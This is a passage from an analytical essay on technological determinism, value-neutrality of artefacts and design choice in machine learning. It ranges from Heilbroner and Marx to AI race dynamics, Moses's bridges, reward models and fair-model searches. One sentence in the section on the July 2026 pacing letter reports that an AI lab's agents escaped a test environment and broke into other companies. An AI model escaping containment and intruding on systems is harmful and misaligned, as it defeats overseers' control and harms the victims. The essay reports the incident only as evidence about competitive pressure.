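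Heilbroner explained this order by two constraints. People can't apply knowledge they don't have, and they can't build what their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one requires large, accurate iron cylinders, and in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to make the piston fit. Other industries must also supply matching parts, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital. Heilbroner's example of a machine invented too early is Babbage's calculator.

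These constraints explain the order of inventions well, but their form much less. In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 fundamentally different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explode. Heilbroner argues that inventions with the same function tend to arrive together, so they can't be accidents. But if there are 21 ways to fly, the knowledge that made flight possible did not determine what an aircraft would be like. In another footnote, Heilbroner observes that modern forecasters predict functions rather than specific machines. A well-informed engineer in 1945 might have predicted automatic machine tools, but would also have needed to know about the Air Force to predict APT.

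Heilbroner began his discussion of adaptation with Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Medieval craftsmen could work at home and at varying times of the day and year. A steam-mill needed workers who came to the factory and kept to a timetable, which the owner enforced by switching the machinery on and off. It also needed managers. But the Soviet Union had similar technology and no capitalists, so Heilbroner thought "the industrial manager" would have been closer to the truth.

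Heilbroner also conceded most of what a moderate defender of the embodiment view would ask for. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country because governments took no interest or there was no market for them. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them, wages were high and there were no guilds. He added that engineers have to consider how educated workers are and what they cost, so a machine will "reflect, as much as mould, the social relationships of work".

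Heilbroner called the resulting position "soft determinism", borrowing the phrase from William James. He limited the problem to an age of "high capitalism and low socialism", when markets and science had set off rapid technical change but public control of it was still rudimentary. If Heilbroner is right, technology seems to develop by itself partly because of how a society is organised.

### Cohen and MacKenzie on Marx

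The remark about mills is poor history. MacKenzie cites research by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could extract more dues from peasants who had to use a central water-mill. In that case, the relation between lord and peasant came first and favoured one kind of mill over another.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx's determinism more carefully in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). An article in the socialist publication Left Voice reduces his defence to two theses. The *development thesis* is that productive forces, which include the tools, materials and skills people use to produce things, tend to develop throughout history. The *primacy thesis* is that their level of development explains the nature of a society's production relations, which determine who controls those forces.

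Cohen's argument for the development thesis starts from human nature. People face scarcity, so they have a reason to produce more with less effort. They are intelligent enough to find improvements and rational enough to keep most of them. Productive power therefore tends to grow in any kind of society.

To argue from there that productive power has primacy, Cohen adds that different social relations suit different levels of it. When production requires large factories, for example, a society in which owners can raise capital and hire freely will develop faster than one that ties peasants to the land. On Cohen's account, relations last while they help productive power grow, and they exist *because* they help. This is a functional explanation, which explains a thing by its effects, and Cohen described how such explanations could work without an effect preceding its cause.

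Even if all of this is correct, it conflicts less with the embodiment view than it seems to. Suppose two looms each weave 40 metres of cloth a day, but the weaver can stop one and only the foreman can stop the other. Cohen's theses concern how much people can produce, which is the same with either loom, so they don't predict which one a factory will have.

Another problem is whose rationality drives development. Cohen's premises fit a farmer who buys a better plough and has less digging to do. In a factory, the person who chooses a machine usually doesn't operate it. If wages are low enough, a rational owner will not buy a labour-saving machine, however much effort it would save the workers. A general tendency to improve technology leads to the choice of a particular machine only when someone has the authority to make that choice.

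MacKenzie argues against reading Marx as a strong technological determinist. Since the forces of production include human skill and knowledge, a theory that gives them primacy is not simply about machines. MacKenzie also borrows the critic Raymond Williams's point that "determine" can mean "set limits to" as well as "compel". On that reading, productive forces set the range within which people act. In Marx's longest discussion of machinery, in the first volume of *Capital*, MacKenzie finds that social relations shaped technology during the rise of large-scale mechanised production, rather than the reverse. A strong determinist reading would therefore require accepting that Marx's general statements contradict his detailed analysis.

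The two readings cover different timescales. Cohen wants to explain why feudalism gave way to capitalism over several centuries, and can allow social relations to influence technology along the way. MacKenzie's evidence concerns particular changes in industry. Engineers choose objectives and datasets over months or years, so a reader who prefers Cohen's account of history could still accept MacKenzie's explanation of how a particular machine was designed.

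### Three senses of determinism

The word "determinism" covers several positions. The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted them in an essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), which also reprints Heilbroner's article.

In *normative* accounts, technology dominates when people let efficiency and productivity override their other values. In *unintended consequences* accounts, technologies escape their makers' control because they have effects that nobody planned or foresaw. In *nomological* accounts, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want.

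Bimber thought that only the nomological account should be called technological determinism. In a normative account, the cause is an attitude, which people could change. Unintended consequences show that people are bad at prediction, but they don't show that only one outcome was possible.

Few of these writers are determinists by this standard. Heilbroner's fixed sequence is nomological in spirit, but his conclusion about "high capitalism" is closer to a normative account, because a society could in principle decide to control its technology. Cohen's theory depends on what people want and how well they reason, as well as on tools. Of the three accounts, only the nomological one directly rules out causal traces of social relations. If engineers choose an objective because their society values efficiency above everything else, we can learn something about that society from the objective.

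### How competition makes a technology look inevitable

If nature doesn't fix the path, something else has to explain why so many societies end up with the same technologies. In 2015 Allan Dafoe, another political scientist, proposed a mechanism he called *military-economic adaptationism*. Some technologies make the groups that adopt them richer or stronger in war. Groups that reject these technologies, and don't change their minds in time, lose territory, customers or members to groups that use them. Eventually almost every surviving group uses them. It then looks as though there was never an alternative, because the groups that chose one have disappeared or abandoned it.

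Suppose ten countries have economies of equal size. Nine reject a technology and grow by 2 percent a year, while the tenth adopts it and grows by 7 percent. After 50 years, each of the nine has grown by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7 and the tenth by a factor of 1.07⁵⁰ ≈ 29.5. The tenth country's share of total output has risen from 10 percent to 29.5 / (29.5 + 9 × 2.7) ≈ 55 percent, so most output now comes from an economy that adopted the technology, even though nine of the ten countries still reject it.

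Dafoe presents this as a theory with limits, mainly of scale. Determinist explanations work best for large groups over long periods, while particular people's interests explain more at smaller scales. The mechanism also requires fierce competition, a technology whose advantages rivals can't get otherwise, and no authority able to enforce a restriction on everyone. If the nine countries in the example could tax the tenth country's exports heavily enough, its advantage might vanish.

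A study summarised by PoliSciData found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more evenly among states, because competition between them is stronger. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also means that the speed of adoption depends on relations between states, which is a difficulty for the view that technology spreads at its own pace.

APT spread just as Dafoe describes, through competition for Air Force contracts, but the Air Force had set the criteria for winning them. If the largest buyer had wanted cheap, simple parts, the same competitive pressure might have favoured record-playback.

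### Determinism about AI

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) is the best-known argument of this kind within AI research. Sutton recalled that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, he argued, but general methods of search and learning that could use increasing computing power did better in the long run, and the researchers' expertise turned out to be a distraction.

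Sutton's lesson supports the path claim because it concerns which methods work, whoever is doing the research. But a method that improves with more computing power can learn to predict which warehouse workers will resign or which will get injured, and the lesson gives no reason to choose one objective over the other.

In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, make a more sweeping argument (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley and say that barriers can only delay its arrival. In their view, people discover the "tech tree", the order in which each technology depends on earlier ones, rather than design it.

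Barnett and colleagues offer evidence similar to Heilbroner's, but with more vivid examples. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by passing electricity through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later.

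Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, concludes from such coincidences that if history were rerun, the same inventions would appear in a very similar order. *Are technologies inevitable?* makes the opposite case, then partly qualifies it. It argues that new technologies combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten components from 100. People have tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and some designs get an early lead by luck.

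Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. But simultaneous invention doesn't show that social relations are replaceable too, because both men lived in industrial economies with patents, investors and manufacturers who wanted light metal. Chemistry explains why they found the same process in 1886, but not why they were both looking for one.

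Barnett and colleagues make a better comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish, whose societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years before they met in 1519. Both had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, dyed cotton clothing and currency. Both also had monarchs, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. This shared hierarchy makes the comparison harder to use, because the shared technology could have come from physical necessity, from the hierarchy or from both.

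The essay's most important argument for AI is about competition. Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could replace it. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them despite international efforts at control. Similarly, they argue, a country that rejects AI will fall far behind. They also expect machines that replace workers to outcompete machines that assist them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

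Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together and could then choose its path through the tech tree. Barnett and colleagues allow for delay and regulation, so their position is less absolute than the stream metaphor suggests. They also have a commercial interest in it, since their company sells automation and the essay ends with a job advertisement. This interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to reject it.

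This view predicts that rival firms and states will converge on the same training objectives even if their owners, laws and politics differ, and that any developer that keeps an unusual objective will lose ground. The embodiment view predicts lasting differences that depend on who is in charge. How far developers have converged depends on how much efficiency limits their choices, but convergence alone would not settle the question, because they might all be responding to the same social pressure.

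### Competition as a social relation

Critics can accept Dafoe's mechanism and still deny that it makes technology autonomous. Competition is a relation between people, and it depends on property, contracts, borders and law. If a company trains a chatbot to please users because it would otherwise lose them to a rival, the objective would have been different without the rival, so the objective carries a causal trace of competition.

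This reply is correct, but it may not establish much. Groups have competed for land and power in most of recorded history, under monarchies, empires and one-party states. If some kind of competition is always present, saying that objectives would be different without it is as uninformative as saying that a different society would have made different things.

The reply becomes useful when it specifies the kind of competition. Laboratories might compete for monthly subscribers, advertising or a military contract, and each contest rewards something different. A laboratory that sells advertising gains when people spend longer with its chatbot, while one that charges a fixed monthly fee may lose money on its heaviest users. If their training objectives differed accordingly, we could identify which social relation had shaped each one. The determinist would be right that neither laboratory had much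 freedom, but the pressure on them would still be social, as the critic argues.

*Technology and Society's Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History? (2026)* opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that determinism has consequences when influential people believe it, whether or not it is true. A laboratory whose leaders think somebody will build a dangerous system anyway has less reason to hold back, and its rivals then have more reason to think the same.

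### The July 2026 letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and counts 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

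The signatories describe Dafoe's mechanism almost exactly. According to the letter, every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories can each race or go slowly. If both go slowly, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each laboratory does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other goes slowly and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had gone slowly.

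Now suppose an agreement lowers any laboratory's payoff from racing by 2. Racing alone then brings 2 instead of 4, and racing together brings 0 instead of 2. Going slowly is now the better choice in both cases, though the technology has not changed. The letter's signatories ask for the means to make such an agreement work, so they treat the pace of development as something people can choose together even if no company can choose it alone.

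Some of the obstacles are legal. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, noted that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues. Rules that discourage agreements between rivals help keep them racing, and a legislature can change those rules. A single company also has some room to act despite the pressure. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, and that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A brief pause after an emergency is far from giving up a technology, but it suggests that the company had some choice.

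The letter is a limited sample of opinion. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask calculated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed it. Senior people were more likely to sign, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. It is therefore better evidence of what the leaders of those companies were willing to say in public than of what most AI developers believe.

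One can also treat the pace of AI development as a choice while believing that its path is fixed. The Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) said in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the path to transformative AI "was laid out ahead of us", and signed the letter nine months later. Barnett and colleagues could accept everything in the letter and reply that transformative AI will still arrive.

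The letter doesn't discuss what objectives and datasets should contain, whose ratings should train a reward model, or who should decide. Two companies could agree to train half as many models a year and keep the same objectives, and either could change its objectives without slowing down. In September 2026, the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws came somewhat closer to the subject in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the companies to coordinate because the companies were building highly capable systems before solving problems of alignment, the task of making a system pursue the aims that people intend for it. Extra time might well change what companies train their models to do, but finding out would require comparing the objectives from before and after a slowdown and seeing whose aims the new ones served.

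## The case that designs are neutral until someone uses or interprets them

Asking whose aims a laboratory's objectives serve assumes that an objective can serve an aim before anyone uses it, which many people would deny. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes two examples of the *neutrality thesis*, which holds that technological artefacts, the objects people make for a purpose, can't embody moral values. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which works equally well for building a house and for torturing someone. The mathematician Hannah Fry observed that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps people deliver pizzas.

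Some sociologists, known as constructivists, object instead that an artefact has no settled political effect apart from the accounts people give of it. Unlike determinists, both constructivists and defenders of neutrality can accept that designers had a real choice, but they doubt that this choice makes the artefact itself political.

### Pitt's search for values in a blueprint

Joseph Pitt gives the fullest defence of the neutrality thesis in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. He argues that artefacts do not embody values because, if they did, observers could identify those values empirically from the artefacts, and they cannot.

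To support the second premise, Pitt imagines the blueprint of a road bridge and asks where the value is. An arrow marks the bridge's height above the road, but that is only a distance. Nobody calls the depth of the roadbed, which is on the same drawing, a moral value, so Pitt sees no reason to call the height one. The finished bridge has a colour and a weight, and Pitt asks what colour or weight a value has. Pitt also asks whose values a university's football stadium would embody, since the president sees prestige in it, the players see a route to a professional career, and the students see everything they like about the university.

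Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, objects that a value could be present even if nobody could detect it. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and they work well partly because most passers-by don't notice their purpose. But as Heyndels replies, anyone who investigates may still be able to identify what people overlook, and Pitt's first premise requires only that.

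Heyndels objects more convincingly that Pitt's questions about colour and weight treat the bridge as a lump of matter. Unlike a lump of steel, a hammer can malfunction. We have to mention a thing's function to describe it as a hammer or a bridge, and engineers and biologists identify functions all the time. The factor of three in the hiring model also has to be described by its function, since it expresses a priority only because of the penalty it multiplies.

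Pitt could accept this and still say that the priority belongs to the engineer. Much of the remaining disagreement is then about words. Pitt allows that technology is value-laden in a trivial sense, because people make value judgements in every decision. For example, the more engineers care about safety relative to cost, the surer they must be that a cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling is safe. Miller answers that artefacts are special because they last. In 2016 the US nuclear arsenal still relied on 1970s computers that used 8-inch floppy disks. Decisions built into such systems can still matter long after the people who made them have retired.

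Pitt also worries that people who deny neutrality will blame machines for their own actions. But Miller points out that arms companies use the neutrality thesis to avoid blame, and that Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as a man who dealt only with technical matters. People can use either belief as an excuse, so that risk doesn't tell us which one is true.

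### The bridges on Long Island

The best-known example in this debate is a set of bridges built by Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s onwards. In the 1980 essay that also described McCormick's moulding machines, Langdon Winner wrote that Moses had deliberately made some 200 overpasses on Long Island too low for buses. Winner said the aim was to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from places such as the public park at Jones Beach.

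Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traces the story to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled noticing decades later how low one bridge was and measuring the next. It was 11 feet high at the kerb, well short of the 14 feet he had in mind. Koppelman's measurement is evidence of the height, but he could only infer the reason for it, so the claim about Moses's intent rests mostly on Shapiro.

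Joerges concludes that the story is false. American parkways already excluded buses and lorries because they began as long, narrow parks for pleasure drives in light carriages. Raising the bridges would have been expensive and would have served vehicles that weren't allowed on the road. People could also reach the beaches using Long Island's dense network of ordinary roads or its railway, which had run from Manhattan since 1877. Joerges still calls Moses a "structural racist" whose policies left race and class relations as they were. Moses also vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, which Caro took as a sign of the same prejudice.

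An opinion article in City Journal adds that a bus company's summer 1937 timetable listed several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. It also notes that African Americans made up less than 5 percent of the city's population in 1930, so most of the people kept out would have been white workers. According to the historian Kenneth Jackson, Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, said their height was due to cost.

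The railway and the bus routes are good evidence that the bridges had little effect on who reached the beach, but much weaker evidence about Moses's motive. The ban on buses is also weaker evidence about his motive than it seems. While the ban lasted, low bridges kept out nobody it didn't already exclude, but a planner who feared that a later government would repeal it would have had a reason to build low.

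Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) reports that Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, later compared the clearances of 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on other parkways of the period with those of the 20 original ones on Moses's Southern State Parkway. Moses's were substantially lower, usually by a foot or more according to Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*.

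This makes it harder to argue that Moses was just following normal practice. Other parkway builders also had to pay for height, so cost alone doesn't explain the difference, though Moses may have had a tighter budget. The measurements are more probable if Moses wanted to keep buses out than if he didn't, so they support Shapiro's account. They can't show whether he objected to the passengers' race, their poverty or the buses themselves. Moses quite possibly built the bridges low to keep buses off his parkways, but this probably didn't keep many people from the beach.

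### Woolgar's objection and Winner's answer

The constructivist sociologist Steve Woolgar criticised the story in 1991 without checking whether it was true. As Joerges presents it, Woolgar complained that writers who insist the effects of technology are open to dispute then treat one effect of the bridges, racial exclusion, as settled. Other people could describe the same bridges as thrifty engineering or as part of a landscape. Woolgar thought sociologists should study these competing versions, including Winner's.

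Later retellings of the story give Woolgar some support. Joerges found that writers who repeated it had called Moses an architect, dated the construction to the 1930s and said the parkways were the only roads to the beaches, none of which was in Winner's essay.

Winner replied in 1993 that such word games were frivolous while technological systems were becoming more dangerous. He later told Joerges, "My point is not explanatory, it is about political choices." This is a reasonable view of what scholars should spend their time on, but it doesn't answer the objection. If Winner wants people to draw a political lesson from the bridges' effects, it matters whether the bridges had those effects.

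Woolgar's approach has the opposite weakness, because it tends to overlook the bridges themselves. A bus 12 feet high will hit a bridge with 11 feet of clearance whether people interpret the bridge as racist, cheap or picturesque. Campanella's choice of which parkways to compare was also an interpretation, but anyone who disagrees with it can measure other bridges.

### What survives if the story is false

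Even if Shapiro misremembered and Moses only wanted to save money, the philosophical case against neutrality would hardly change. Heyndels points out that the neutrality thesis is that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Pitt's challenge would also still apply, because one can ask where the value is in the blueprint of any bridge, real or imaginary.

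The historical case would be weakened more, because Joerges considers the bridges Winner's only immediately plausible example of someone deliberately designing a social effect into an artefact. A hypothetical bridge can show that such design is conceivable, but not that it has ever happened or is common.

But Winner also made a broader claim that doesn't depend on secret motives. He wrote that in the most important cases the "technological deck has been stacked long in advance" to favour certain interests, so it makes little sense to ask whether the result was intended. Joerges's own history fits this claim surprisingly well. Parkways suited people with cars, and the rule against buses was older than Moses's plans. The only exception Joerges mentions is the parkway from Washington to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon, where the bus lobby won access after a long dispute. Many visitors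 there had reached the capital by train or plane and needed public transport.

A claim about a causal trace requires this kind of comparison, in which different users and a stronger lobby coincided with a different rule. It is only one case, however, and because Joerges doesn't say how high the Mount Vernon bridges were, it is more direct evidence of a trace of these relations in the traffic rule than in the bridges.

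### When does an artefact embody a value?

Philosophers who reject neutrality still have to say which values an artefact embodies, because if every possible use counted, a bread knife would embody murder. In 2014 Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes proposed that an artefact embodies a value only if people designed it for that value and using it promotes the value because of that design. Their main example is a sea dike, which engineers design for safety and which does protect people from floods. A bread knife doesn't meet the first condition for murder, since its makers didn't design it for killing. A badly made pacemaker doesn't meet the second condition for wellbeing, since it doesn't promote the patient's wellbeing even though its makers designed it to.

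Van de Poel extended this account to AI in 2020. He distinguished the values that designers intend, the values that a system embodies and the values that people realise by using it. A system that learns can also *disembody* a value, by adapting until it no longer promotes that value as its designers intended. His hardest case is a recommender system that traps people among opinions like their own, though its designers meant only to serve customers. Van de Poel says that the system fails to embody good values such as respect and truth, rather than embodying bad ones, but that its designers have a duty to redesign it once the harm becomes systematic. Users can also redesign an artefact without physically altering it, by working out a new way to use it and teaching others.

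Michael Klenk objected in 2021 to basing an artefact's values on its designer's intentions, because nobody can see those intentions. That view also implies that two physically identical objects embody different values if their makers wanted different things, and that an artefact's values can never properly change, because its history is fixed. Klenk instead bases values on *affordances*, the actions an artefact makes possible for certain people in certain conditions. A chair, for example, affords sitting even when it is empty. On this account, an artefact embodies a positive value if there is reason to welcome what it enables, and a negative one if there is reason to oppose it.

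The difficulty is that almost anything can be used to do almost anything. Klenk discusses a comic film in which a murderer spends years killing someone with a spoon. Klenk would give the spoon's capacity to kill little or no weight, because we should consider how many people could use it this way, how likely they are to succeed and how normal the circumstances are. These criteria are sensible, but people will disagree about which circumstances are normal. Klenk avoids guessing at designers' intentions, but has to make more judgements about users.

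### One reward model, four verdicts

Suppose a company pays annotators for each pair of chatbot answers they compare, and asks them to choose the more helpful one. They work quickly and treat length as a sign of effort, so they choose longer answers more often than the content justifies. The reward model learns this preference and, when two answers contain the same information, gives the longer one 0.2 points more for every extra 50 words. Developers then train a chatbot to maximise the score, and it becomes long-winded, although nobody wanted that.

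A year later, the company discovers the preference. It keeps the reward model and, without changing the model's weights, starts recommending the chatbot to students who want full explanations. The explanations turn out to help them.

| Account | Before anyone notices | After the company recommends it to students |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | It embodies no value | It embodies no value |
| Van de Poel and Kroes, 2014 | It doesn't embody thoroughness, because nobody designed it for that | Still not, if only the original design counts |
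| Van de Poel, 2020 | It doesn't embody thoroughness, for the same reason | It does, because the new plan for its use is a redesign |
| Klenk, 2021 | It embodies a negative value for people in a hurry and a positive one for students | The same, but the positive value may count for more if most users are students |

On both of van de Poel's accounts, the reward model could have embodied helpfulness from the start, but only if training on it makes answers more helpful. If the padding outweighs any improvement, the reward model resembles the bad pacemaker. The 2020 account also applies to whole systems. If the company added a rule that cut every answer to 100 words, the chatbot service could embody brevity even though its reward model still rewarded length.

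Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has features that are necessary for some value-laden function and have no other reasonable justification. The bars on the bench probably meet this condition, but the reward model's preference for length probably doesn't, because a good explanation often needs more words. Miller presents the condition only as sufficient, though, so failing it doesn't make the reward model neutral. Heyndels holds that harmful functions can make an artefact value-laden even if nobody intended them, so under that view the question is whether the long answers do any harm.

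These philosophers could agree on every fact about the reward model and still disagree about whether it embodies a value, because they differ on whether intentions, consequences or both should count. An auditor who reports only that a model "embodies" a value therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

### Whether neutrality rules out a causal trace

Someone can deny that the reward model embodies any value and still accept that it carries a causal trace. Pitt's thesis is about where values are located, and a causal trace need not express any value, as with the warehouse's five-point rating scale.

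To test whether piecework affected the reward model, the company could hire a second group of annotators from the same population, pay them by the hour, and give them the same instructions and pairs of answers. It could then train a second reward model in the same way. Suppose the reward for 50 extra words fell from 0.2 points to 0.05, and repeating the experiment gave similar results. The difference of 0.15 would be a causal trace of how the company paid its annotators, even though it reached the model through the data. If the reward stayed at 0.2, the preference would need another explanation, perhaps that people like long answers. Pitt, van de Poel and Klenk could keep their verdicts in the table with either result.

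Woolgar's objection is harder to dismiss because it could apply to any causal claim, including this one. But the experiment measures words and points, which people can count in the same way even if they disagree about whether a long answer is thorough or padded. They could also settle whether piecework had changed the reward model without agreeing on whether piecework is exploitation or a convenient way to earn money.

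## How much choice technical efficiency leaves

Paying annotators by the hour can change the reward model a company uses only if more than one reward model would have been good enough. Determinists and their critics disagree about how often that is so. If performance requirements fixed every detail of a design, employers, customers and governments would have no design choices to make, and Feenberg's argument that technical requirements leave several designs open would not apply to machine learning. Computer scientists have measured how much choice performance requirements leave once a developer has decided what to predict, but they have mostly set aside that earlier decision, where developers probably have the most choice.

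### Equally accurate models

Of all the models the warehouse company could train to predict which applicants will stay two years, the *set of good models* contains those whose error rate is within a small margin of the lowest. If the best model has an error rate of 9.8 percent and the margin is half a percentage point, the set includes every model with an error rate of 10.3 percent or less.

An error rate counts mistakes regardless of whom they harm, so models in this set can treat people very differently. Suppose the company tests two models on 1,000 applicants, 800 from the near side of town and 200 from the far side. It would have had to hire all of them for a while to know who stayed. Each model wrongly rejects 100 people who would have stayed and makes no other mistakes.

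| | Mistakes, near side (800 people) | Mistakes, far side (200 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 100 |
| Model B | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 100 |

Both models are 90 percent accurate, but B wrongly rejects three times as many people from the far side as A does. If both make the same mistake about 30 applicants, each also wrongly rejects 70 people whom the other accepts. So 140 applicants would get a different answer depending on which model the company used, and the company couldn't choose between the models on accuracy.

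Equally accurate models can give different answers for the same case, which *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) calls *predictive multiplicity*. Models can also reach the same answers in different ways, as when one credit model relies on gender and another on income and tax payments. Developers switch from one equally accurate model to another whenever they change the input features, the training examples, the type of model or the random numbers that training starts from.

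Black and colleagues prove that models close to the best possible predictor agree more as they improve, because there is normally only one such predictor and models that approach it also approach one another. But most real models are far from it. Developers often improve accuracy by making models more complex, which also makes them more sensitive to chance differences in training, so disagreement can rise along with accuracy.

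### When nobody chooses

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. On ordinary photographs, the 50 models had almost the same accuracy, averaging 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

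They also trained ten versions of a model that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types. For one type, accuracy varied between versions more than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). But the team tested four types, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11 percent of the time, so this is much weaker evidence than the pixelation result.

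These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that performance determines the model. But they don't support the embodiment view, because a random seed is not a social relation. If the company trains one model, sees that it is 90 percent accurate and stops, it gets A or B by chance. A social relation affects which model it gets only if it leads somebody to look at more than one model or at something besides accuracy.

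### Searching for a less discriminatory model

American discrimination law gives companies a reason to do both. A rejected applicant can show that a model selects one group less often than another, and the company can answer that its business requires the model. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the business equally well with a smaller gap between the groups.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a simple way to find one. They trained 100 models of the same kind on slightly different samples of the data, chose the one with the smallest gap between groups, and checked it on new data. On a dataset recording whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, this reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, with no statistically clear loss of performance. For random forests, which combine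 many decision trees, the gap fell by about 1 point and performance improved slightly. For logistic regression, a simpler formula, the gap fell by 1.7 points but performance also fell. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search had no measurable effect.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) worked out when a company can reasonably stop training new models. On their credit and housing datasets, each new model after about the sixtieth brought a gain of only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. Retraining therefore gives a company some choice among models, but not much, and the company can get most of that choice with relatively little retraining.

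Much larger reductions are possible in principle. Suppose 1,000 applicants belong to two groups of 500, and 300 people in the first group and 200 in the second would stay. A perfect model selects exactly those people, which is 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. Removing the gap requires reversing at least 100 decisions, for example by rejecting 50 stayers from the first group and accepting 50 leavers from the second. The result is 90 percent accurate. A company whose model makes 100 or more mistakes on these applicants therefore can't say that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this, but their proof assumes someone who already knows who would stay. It shows that an equally accurate model without the gap can exist, but not that the company could find it.

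How hard a company must look for a less discriminatory model is a legal question. Black, Koepke and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue for a duty to search in housing, employment and credit. Hays and colleagues found that official guidance is inconsistent about how much extra cost a company must accept. In 2020 the US housing department stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" for a fairer alternative, but in 2023 it said that some added cost would not rule one out. A company could therefore be allowed to reject a slightly more expensive model under the earlier standard but not under the later one. If it deployed that model because of the later rule, its choice would be an effect of its relation to the state.

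### Calibration and equal error rates

Even a company that wants to be fair may have to choose between two reasonable standards. Scores are *calibrated* if they mean the same thing in every group, so that 70 percent of the people in each group who score 0.7 stay. For *equal error rates*, the model must misclassify the same share of stayers in every group, and the same share of leavers.

In the same two groups of 500, a model might select 300 people from the first, of whom 240 stay, and 200 from the second, of whom 160 stay. In both groups, 80 percent of the people selected stay, and the model selects 80 percent of the stayers. But it also selects 60 of the first group's 200 leavers (30 percent) and 40 of the second group's 300 (13 percent), so a leaver in the first group is more than twice as likely to get a job.

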